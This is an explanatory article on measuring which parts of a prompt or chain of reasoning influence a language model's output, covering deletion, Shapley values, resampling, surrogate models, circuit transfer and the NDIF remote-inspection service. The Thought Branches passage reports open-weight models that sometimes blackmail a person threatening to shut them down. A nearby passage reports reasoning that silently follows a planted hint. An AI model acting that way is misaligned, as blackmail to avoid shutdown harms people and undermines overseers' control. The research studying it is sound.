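
The table shows two invented cases with sentences A and B. In one, either sentence alone raises the log-odds to 1.39, while the other case requires both.

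| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds with only A | 1.39 | 0 |
| Log-odds with only B | 1.39 | 0 |
| Log-odds with both | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1.39 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When either sentence is enough, whichever comes first adds 1.39 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.69. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, whereas the leave-one-out scores here add up to zero or to twice the effect. But the Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they don't show whether one sentence is enough or both are needed. To find out, the user has to look at the results for the individual combinations.

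Computing exact Shapley values for 40 sentences requires testing all 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, so researchers sample random orders in which to add the sentences. *TracLLM* (2025), which deals with long contexts, notes that this gives poor results with few orders and takes a lot of computation with many.

In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) avoid rerunning the model. They have a language model list the main points of an answer and rate how well each source supports each point, then calculate exact Shapley values from the ratings. In one test with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley agreed well with human labels of the relevant sources and used 5.4% of the tokens the full calculation needed. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

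MaxShapley measures support, which is different from influence. A source can support an answer that the model would have given from memory anyway. MaxShapley can't detect such cases because it never removes a source and runs the model again.

### Random deletions and fitted models

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many randomly chosen sentences from the context at once and measures the probability p of the original reply given those that remain. It repeats this for different random subsets, converts each p to ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

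For example, suppose the fitted model starts at −3 and adds 2 if sentence A is present and 1 if sentence B is present. It predicts a probability of 0.05 for the original reply with neither sentence, 0.27 with only A, 0.12 with only B and 0.50 with both.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 versions of the prompt, each with random sentences deleted, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 versions.

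The ContextCite paper tested the method on summaries and question answering with two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The test was to remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the reply fell. When it used 32 deletions to compute its scores, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, which included leave-one-out and adding up attention weights. The attention method came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. So someone who can run ContextCite but can't see the attention weights would sometimes identify the important sentences better than someone who only adds up those weights.

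Liu and colleagues later reported that their approximations matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they defined accuracy as agreement with leave-one-out scores, which favours methods designed to approximate those scores.

A linear model misses interactions, such as when the reply needs both A and B. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) replace it with a set of decision trees, which can represent combinations. They found that when a large combination of words matters, its smaller parts usually matter too, which makes the important combinations much easier to find. Their method predicted the effects of new deletions about 15% to 25% better than LASSO and used about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

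The cost for a 40-sentence context varies widely:

| Method | Versions of the prompt | Calls at 100 samples per version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, paragraphs first | 20 | 2,000 |
| ContextCite with 32 deletions | 32 | 3,200 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 | 4,100 |
| ProxySPEX, in the range tested | About 430 to 1,700 | About 43,000 to 170,000 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | Up to 3,902 | Up to 390,200 |

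The middle column also gives the number of calls needed if the API can score the original reply directly. The last column assumes a short answer that the user can count.

Some newer methods are more efficient but need access to the model's internals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that methods like ContextCite must fit a new model for every example, and learns to predict influence from attention weights instead. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates every leave-one-out score. For long prompts, the number of model evaluations it needs depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of tokens. The proof assumes that the effects of complicated interactions shrink quickly enough. The method calculates how the output would respond to partly masking each token's attention, so it can't run through a text API.

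### Resampling a model's reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its earlier sentences become part of the context. Deleting one and scoring the old answer is not enough to measure its influence, because the model might have reasoned differently without that sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many continuations from each point in the reasoning.

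They used a 14-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, which gave 20 chains averaging 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To test a sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they selected the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They then compared the final answers from these continuations with those from the first set using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

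Suppose the answers split 80–20 when the sentence is present and 50–50 when the model writes something else. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. If the sentence made no difference to the split, the divergence would be 0.

This uses far more tokens than editing a prompt. An average chain needs about 14,400 continuations, with those that keep one sentence reused as the comparison for the next. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the total is roughly 30 million tokens per chain.

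An older test, which uses less compute, interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. The two tests can give different results. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading toward 20, which is wrong, and its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, and accuracy jumped because most continuations from there reached the right answer, 19. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13, since the model had not yet done the conversion. Across all the chains, planning and reconsidering earlier steps came out as more important with resampling, while calculations came out as more important with forced answers.

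Bogdan and colleagues also had access to the model's internals, so they could compare resampling with attention. They blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. Still, resampling is a poor guide to which earlier sentences directly affect a later one.

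Another difficulty is that a model may repeat a deleted idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. It tests this method on a scenario in which four open-weight models sometimes blackmail a person who threatens to shut them down. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

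They also found that inserting hand-written sentences into the reasoning changed behaviour much less than inserting sentences the model had produced itself at that point. The model often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit. A researcher who edits reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects behaviour.

One of their experiments is a text version of activation patching. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose cases where the model's reasoning followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied increasingly long portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of wrong answers generally rose gradually as they copied more sentences, so the hint had slightly influenced many steps rather than decisively influencing one.

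Newer methods use less compute but need log-probabilities for supplied text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each step once and measure how this changes the log-probability of every later step. For five prompt sentences and 144 reasoning steps, that takes about 150 runs of the model instead of thousands of continuations. This test can't show what the model would have written without the step, because it keeps the later steps unchanged.

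*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probability of the answer after each reasoning step. This probability often settles well before the reasoning ends, and stopping there could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. An outsider who edited a late step and saw no change might therefore have learned only that the answer was already settled.

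These experiments depend on reading the model's reasoning, stopping it and continuing from an edited version. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 can't do any of this with its hidden reasoning. They can instead ask a model to work through a problem in its visible reply, paste part of that reply into a new prompt and ask the model to continue. GPT-6 Sol allows this with its hidden reasoning turned off. But the pasted steps are then in the user's message, which may affect how the model treats them, and users can learn little from the experiment about the model's hidden reasoning.

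### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered takes much less sampling. Researchers can test its explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations raised the accuracy of such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with other language models making the predictions. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But explanations sometimes failed badly. In one dilemma about whether a car should swerve, a model's choice contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers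 changed the questions.

Explanations are much worse than deletion at identifying which steps mattered. Wei and colleagues asked models to rank earlier steps by their importance for each later one, then removed the top-ranked steps and measured how far the log-probability of the later step fell. On school mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter model's own rankings scored 89, or 107 when it was given an example to follow. Rankings by a much larger model scored 136, and the deletion method scored 231. The test favours deletion because it measures much the same thing as the deletion method, but the gap is large and appeared with all four models.

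Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes this and cites evidence that such requests affect accuracy. A user can avoid this by getting the answer first and asking for the explanation in a separate request.

Self-explanations are useful evidence about behaviour and a quick source of hypotheses. If the model names one sentence as decisive, the user can test it with 200 samples, half of them without the sentence, instead of the 4,100 needed to test the whole context. This won't find influences that the model leaves out, and the blackmail experiments suggest that a stated reason can have almost no effect on the decision. These studies also haven't shown that a model can report where its attention heads attended.

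### Unnatural prompts and different circuits

Deleting part of a prompt can make the rest harder to interpret. If a prompt reads "Anna has the key. She left at noon", removing the first sentence leaves "She" without a name to refer to. This alone may change the answer, even if the model never used the fact about the key. Chlenski and colleagues warn that such deletions can have unintended effects and may not be appropriate for claims about circuits.

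Replacing words often causes less disruption. In the "Mary and John" sentences, a user could change "John gave a drink to" to "Anna gave a drink to". The sentence still reads naturally, but "John" now appears only once. If the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" fall sharply, the repetition of "John" mattered. The experiment could not show which heads detect the repetition, or whether they resemble the ones in GPT-2 small.

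Different mechanisms can respond to an edit in the same way. In the banana question, changing "yellow" to "red" would turn "Yes" into "No" whether the model compared the stated colour with a remembered one or used the separate groups of heads that Kamath and colleagues found.

An edit may also change the circuit behind an output without changing the output itself. The "Mary and John" circuits that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small depended on which name came first, but a user who reversed the names and still got "Mary" might reasonably conclude that the order made no difference.

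## Using an open model to explain a closed one

Changing the input can show which parts of a prompt matter to a closed model, but not which heads or features are involved. One workaround is to find an open-weight model that gives the same answers, trace the circuit there, and infer that the closed model works similarly. The open model is then called a surrogate for the closed model, which is the target.

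Suppose a hosted model and Gemma-2 2B both complete the "Mary and John" sentence with "Mary". A researcher traces the circuit in Gemma and concludes that the hosted model has a similar one. This inference assumes that the two models also respond alike to related prompts, that their answers depend on the same words, and that similar internal steps lead from those words to the answer. It also assumes that the researcher traced Gemma's circuit correctly. An API that returns log-probabilities lets the researcher compare the answers and the words they depend on, but not the internal steps.

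The two models must also process the same text. If the hosted model generates hidden reasoning tokens before it answers, a surrogate given only the question performs a different computation.

### Four measures of agreement

In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well eleven models can stand in for one another: four from Qwen 2.5, four from Llama, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the five smallest open models themselves and used APIs for the other six, including three large Llama models whose weights are public. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 models, which return no log-probabilities.

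The models answered questions from four benchmarks. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage, and WinoGrande has fill-in-the-blank questions with two options. ANLI has questions about whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and RACE has reading questions with four options. The researchers deleted each sentence of a prompt in turn and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. They also deleted single words.

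| Measure | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Two models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution fidelity | How two models' log-odds change after the same deletion | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic fidelity | An internal quantity in both models, such as attention to each sentence | Internals of both |
| Cross-level fidelity | An internal quantity in the surrogate and attributions in the target | Internals of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

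For tasks with two possible answers, each measure is a squared correlation, r². It is 1 if one model's values are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them. If deleting each of three sentences in turn changes one model's log-odds by 2, 1 and 0 and another's by 4, 2 and 0, their attribution fidelity is 1, even though the second model's changes are twice as large.

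### Agreement on answers and on reasons

These are the medians across pairs of models on BoolQ:

| Measure | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution fidelity | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Agreement on average attention (open models only) | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Average attention in one model against attributions in another | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The models' answers matched more closely than their attributions to sentences, and their attributions to individual words matched least. For pairs of an open and a hosted model, the median attribution fidelity was 0.404 for sentences and 0.130 for words. Sentence scores for these pairs ranged from 0.031 to 0.555, so the choice of surrogate made a large difference.

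Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions to measure how much the two models could agree without either responding to a sentence's content. They swapped attributions only between segments with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After shuffling, an r² of 0.175 remained. Nearly all of it came from the question, because deleting the question moves both models away from their original answers. For sentences in the passage alone, the shuffled r² was 0.017, compared with a real attribution fidelity of 0.404.

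Each model was also run five times to measure how far random variation limits agreement. The open models gave identical results every time. The lowest ceiling on agreement for any pair was 0.913, for GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement.

The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, which sometimes left out "true" or "false" and made comparison impossible. The researchers dropped these cases, in which the hosted model was most confident. These cases made up about a quarter of the segments for pairs that included GPT-4.1. The results therefore mainly describe the hosted models when they were less certain.

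### Separating the prompts by correct answer

The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity is partly a product of mixing true and false questions. Suppose two models give these log-odds of "true" for six questions:

| | True | True | True | False | False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 5 | 6 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 5 | −5 | −4 | −5 |

Across all six questions, r² between the two models' confidence is 0.96, but it is 0 within the true questions and 0 within the false ones. The models agree on the answers, but within either group, model A's confidence does not predict model B's. The overall gap between true and false questions affects attributions much less, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the gap cancels out.

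Chlenski and colleagues found the same effect in BoolQ:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The reversal in the last two rows is harder to interpret because keeping only questions that both models got right removes every case where their log-odds had opposite signs. This narrows the range of predictions, which tends to lower the correlation.

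Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, the ranking by prediction fidelity closely matched the ranking by attribution fidelity, with a correlation of 0.94. But high prediction fidelity doesn't show that two models rely on the same evidence.

Agreement also depends on the kind of change. In a separate test on 400 ANLI questions, the researchers replaced the instructions with ten alternatives and compared how the models' log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.840, but the r² between their shifts was only 0.095. Even a model from the same company can be a poor guide to how another will respond to new instructions.

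### When Qwen 2.5-14B identifies GPT-4o's evidence

Reliability varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o in the study, was much more reliable on prompts where Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence. To find these prompts, Chlenski and colleagues deleted each passage sentence in turn, measured how much support Qwen's answer lost, and ranked the prompts by the largest loss. This ranking requires no data from GPT-4o.

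Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence in 82% of the top third of prompts and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Word overlap could therefore explain much of Qwen's success there, but not all of it.

The pattern held for all six hosted models, with matches of 76–86% in the top third and 43–53% in the rest. Llama 3.1-8B did almost as well as Qwen. Ranking prompts by the surrogate's confidence did not work, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

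Qwen answered "true" to most of the prompts in the top third. A "true" answer often depends on a sentence that states the fact, but a "false" answer may depend on information missing from the passage, which deleting text can't reveal.

Surrogates also did badly at explaining mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models' top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66–80% of the time. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who often want to explain a closed model's errors.

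### The access–validity inversion

Chlenski and colleagues call their results an "access-validity inversion". Attention, which requires access to a model's internals, was very similar across models but hardly predicted which sentences affected the answer. Deleting sentences measures that effect directly and requires only an API.

The r² of 0.002 makes attention look worse than it is, because attention weights are never negative but attributions can be. If one sentence raises the log-odds by 2 and another lowers them by 2, a model may attend equally to both. Comparing attention with the absolute size of the attributions raised r² to 0.199. Part of that came from the question, which received the most attention and had the largest effect. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.136.

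Another internal measure did much better. The researchers measured how far each deletion moved the surrogate's final vector, in any direction. On passage sentences, this distance explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Internal access can therefore help, although this measure also depends on deleting text.

Averaging attention over every head and layer discards most of the information a circuit analyst would use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* instead gives each head its own coefficient, learned from random deletions in 2,000 examples. In tests on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the weighted attention scores predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that rerun the model many times for each reply. The plain average was less accurate for both models. But these tests compared attention and deletions in the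 same model, so they don't show that one model's attention can explain another's replies.

Even well-chosen attention weights are only part of a circuit, and Chlenski and colleagues did not trace any circuits.

This comparison also favors deletion because it uses deletion to measure success. When two sentences give the same fact, deleting only one may change little, so both can get an attribution near zero. Attention to both would then look misleading, even if the model uses both.

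In all four benchmarks, the model chooses among a few fixed answers. A long reply involves many choices, each influenced by the words already written, and two models usually write different words. The log-odds of a single answer can't measure agreement between models on long replies.

The results are good evidence against treating similar attention maps as a sign that two models work the same way. They don't show that a circuit traced in a surrogate would be a worse guide than deletion.

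### Do the same circuits appear in different models?

The older evidence was encouraging. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the "Mary and John" task, models of very different sizes used similar steps and the same types of attention heads, including name movers, though the larger models' circuits had more components.

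Both GPT-2 small and Pythia have heads that lower the scores of names already mentioned. In GPT-2 small, these heads work against the correct name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. A researcher using GPT-2 small as a surrogate for Pythia would correctly expect such heads to exist but would get their effect backwards.

Models can also write similar text in different ways. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write the second. They then replaced the internal values at one token with values from a run on a line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the values in every layer:

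| Model | Values replaced at the rhyme word | Values replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme there from the last word of the first line. The other models used the rhyme word directly. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

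Probes could predict the coming rhyme from internal values at the line break in the largest model of each family, so reading those values alone would not have revealed the difference. Neither family nor size alone explains it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B, an older and smaller model than Gemma-3-12B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

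Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it planned the word "rabbit" before writing the second line and chose earlier words to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme features often changed the final word, but the words before it did not fit the new rhyme any better. Someone using one of these Qwen models as a surrogate for Haiku would probably have concluded that Haiku doesn't plan its lines this way.

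Some circuits seem to carry over between models. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for questions requiring several steps of reasoning look similar in Gemma-2 2B and Claude, despite the huge difference in size. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models that write code and found that both had circuits for the same concepts but processed those concepts at different depths. A surrogate may therefore be a better guide to what information a closed model represents than to where or how the model uses it.

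### Differences caused by the tracing method

Circuits traced in two models can differ because the models differ or because the tracing is unreliable. Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two tracing methods applied to the same task and model produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

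*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from different groups of sentences overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of the same group. Low overlap between a surrogate's circuits and another model's may therefore be noise. Checking whether the same intervention has the same effect in both models is more informative.

A circuit found in an open model may also depend on the prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails to explain the same model's behaviour on another. If a circuit doesn't transfer between two wordings within one model, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to a closed model.

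Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They trained a mapping from components in the small model to components in the large one. The scores below, for multiple-choice questions, measure how much of the large model's performance survives when only the predicted circuit stays intact, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

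| Models | Untrained mapping | Best trained mapping | Circuit traced directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

Shao and colleagues describe the Qwen result as recovering 28% of the direct score, but the untrained mapping already reaches 23%, so the small model's circuit added very little. Training the mapping also requires changing the larger model's internal values, so the method can't work on a closed model. The models in each pair come from the same family and differ in size by at most a factor of eight. The gap between a small open model and a leading closed one is probably much wider.

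### Training a surrogate on the target's outputs

A researcher could try to build a better surrogate by distilling the closed model into an open one. This should make the two models' answers more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that their circuits will be similar.

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers and was trained on GPT-2 small's outputs. One task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Both models could do it, but the logit difference in favor of the right number was larger in GPT-2 small (6.12) than in DistilGPT2 (3.75).

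The circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had similar broad functions but different components. GPT-2 has an early head that attends to earlier, similar items in the series, and DistilGPT2 has no equivalent. DistilGPT2 also combined several functions in single components and depended more heavily on each component. Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in a pair of BERT models and a pair of Llama models.

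Some change is unavoidable when the student is smaller. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) points out that DistilGPT2 has only six layers, so some components in GPT-2's upper layers have no direct counterpart in it. A student of the same size might match its teacher better.

This kind of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A student imitating a hosted model usually has only the model's text to learn from, which contains less information about the teacher, so there is no reason to expect its circuits to match the teacher's more closely.

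*Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which trains chosen components of the student to behave like those of the teacher. The resulting students had mechanisms closer to the teacher's and outperformed students trained on outputs alone. But this approach requires access to the teacher's internal values.

### How to check a surrogate

These checks assume that the target returns log-probabilities. If it doesn't, the researcher has to estimate them by sampling.

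1. Choose the behaviour to explain and collect prompts that show it, including several wordings and some cases where the target makes mistakes. Set some of the prompts aside for the final test.

2. Compare the two models' log-odds separately for each correct answer. Reject surrogates that give different answers, and don't use a surrogate to explain an error that it doesn't make itself.

3. Delete or replace the same parts of each prompt in both models and compare the attributions. With prompts like those in BoolQ, which average about eight segments, 100 prompts require roughly 940 calls to the target, or 94,000 if each version needs 100 samples. Compare the result with shuffled attributions, with repeated runs of the target and with a simple rule such as word overlap.

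4. Trace the surrogate's circuit on these prompts, preferably with two methods, and test it by changing internal values. Then do the same in an open model from another family. If the two models agree on the answers but have different circuits, the answers can't show which circuit the target has, if it has either.

5. Use the circuit to predict how the target will respond to a new edit, and choose an edit for which another plausible mechanism predicts something different. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the circuit in GPT-2 small depends on the repetition of "John". If "he gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", the name no longer repeats, but "Mary" is still the natural answer. A circuit that relies only on repetition predicts a sharp fall in the log-odds of "Mary" over "John", while a mechanism that works out who "he" is predicts a much smaller one. If the target's log-odds hardly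 change, the surrogate's circuit is at best an incomplete explanation. If they fall sharply, the target probably relies on the repetition too, though perhaps through different heads.

6. Repeat the comparison whenever the provider may have changed the model. When Chlenski and colleagues reran GPT-4o about two months after their first test, its attributions had a correlation of 0.891 with the original ones, compared with 0.953 between runs made around the same time.

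## Interfaces that let outsiders inspect a model

Some open-weight models that could serve as surrogates are too large for most laboratories to run. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so ten 80-gigabyte GPUs cannot hold them. Researchers can study such models remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF runs the model on its own machines, like a commercial API, but lets users read and change the model's internal values.

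### How an experiment reaches NDIF

Users write experiments for NDIF in Python with NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how a request works:

1. The user writes ordinary PyTorch code that refers to points inside the model, such as the output of layer 5, and marks the values to return with `.save()`.
2. NNsight records these operations instead of running them. The record, called an intervention graph, states which internal values the experiment reads, what it does with them and where it writes the results.
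3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to a copy of the model that is already in memory.
4. The model processes the prompt, and the user's operations run at the chosen points.
5. The user's computer downloads the saved values and nothing else.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

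An intervention graph can't contain a loop. An edit at layer 10 can use a value from layer 5, but not one from layer 15 of the same run, because the model hasn't computed it yet. A user who needs the later value can put two runs in one request and use the value from the first in the second.

The graph also makes it safer for users to share a model. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each researcher needed a separate copy. On NDIF, an experiment's changes last only for its own run, so the next user gets the original model. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users take turns on one copy, and the developers planned to combine several experiments in a single pass.

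### Speed and the cost of moving data

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 of the "Mary and John" sentences. On a server with four H100 GPUs, NNsight took 6.0 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 seconds to run the experiment. NDIF avoids the loading time but adds a communication delay, which was roughly the same for every model size. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster for those with about 3 billion or more. These timings don't show how long a user would wait when the service is busy.

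NDIF had a larger advantage over Petals, another system for sharing large models. Petals sends internal values to the user's computer for editing, and the user's computer sends them back. For 32 prompts of 17 tokens and a residual stream with 4,096 entries, one layer's values total about 4.5 megabytes, which take about 0.07 seconds to send in each direction over the test's 60-megabyte-per-second connection. NDIF can make the edit and compute the logit difference on its own server, then return only 32 numbers.

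The same approach would help with attention patterns. The full patterns for a 16,384-token prompt take 275 gigabytes in Llama-3.1-8B, but the last row of one head is only 33 kilobytes. If the user's code selects that row on the server, the connection is no longer a bottleneck, though the server still has to compute the row.

### Models and access rules

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, with other models loaded on demand. NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models. Access is free but requires a key. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, but anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. Workbench is a browser version for people who don't want to write code.

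None of the listed models comes near the strongest closed models of late 2026, but NDIF could still help researchers work on larger models than they usually do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that in 2024 the median publicly released model was 10.3 times as large as the median model studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020.

### Attention weights are still off by default

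NNsight gives access to the inputs and outputs of a model's modules. Attention weights are intermediate values inside the attention module, so they take extra work to reach. Dumas (2025) describes *nnterp*, a wrapper around NNsight that provides them for many open-weight models. Users have to set `enable_attention_probs=True` when loading the model, which requires the slower eager attention. When the paper came out in November 2025, this feature was not yet reliable for gpt-oss models, and remote execution on NDIF was still only planned.

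The wrapper finds the attention weights by looking for a particular variable in Hugging Face's code, so it can break if a new release renames that variable. When it loads a model, it therefore checks, among other things, that each row of weights sums to one and that changing a value affects the output.

Users can also edit the attention weights. nnterp's *Advanced Features* shows how to remove all attention to the first token and rescale the rest. In the "Anna lost her" example, the weights for "her" were 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Removing "Anna" and rescaling gives 0, 0.269 and 0.731, and the head's output changes from (7.1, 1.4) to about (1.5, 4.2). The edit has to skip the first token's own row, because that row has only one weight and rescaling it would divide zero by zero.

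This is a cleaner test than deleting "Anna" from the prompt, because the other tokens keep their values in that layer and only what the head collects from "Anna" changes.

### Replaying a finished reply

A researcher can get attention patterns after the model has generated its reply by saving the tokens of the prompt and reply, then running the whole sequence once through a copy of the model that records internal values. For example, the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows that a single TransformerLens call returns the attention patterns and residual stream at every layer.

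The replay doesn't repeat the random sampling, because the tokens are already fixed. A 2,000-token reply that took about 2,000 decode steps to generate needs only one pass to replay.

Replay works because of the causal mask. In the first layer, the query, key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token, and the mask blocks all later keys, so the output at that position is the same whether or not later tokens are present. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors and produces the same output, as does every layer after it. Each row of the replayed attention pattern thus matches the row from the original decode step.

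In "Anna lost her", the row for "lost" has scores of 1, 1 and 0 for the three tokens before softmax. The mask must set the weight of "her" to zero, because "her" had not yet been processed during the original computation.

| Mask | Numbers added to the scores | Weights on "Anna", "lost" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Correct | 0, 0, −∞ | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Wrong | 1, 1, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |

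Hugging Face warns about a mistake that can happen when users supply their own attention mask and mark allowed tokens with 1 and blocked tokens with 0. The attention weights still sum to one, so checking their sum would miss the error. A better check is whether every weight on a later token is exactly zero.

### When a replay doesn't match

The researcher should save the token IDs as well as the text, since tokenizing the text again may produce different tokens. For example, a model might generate "keys" as "key" followed by "s", while the tokenizer would turn the same text into a single token. The record also has to include system instructions, formatting tokens and any hidden reasoning, because the model could attend to all of them.

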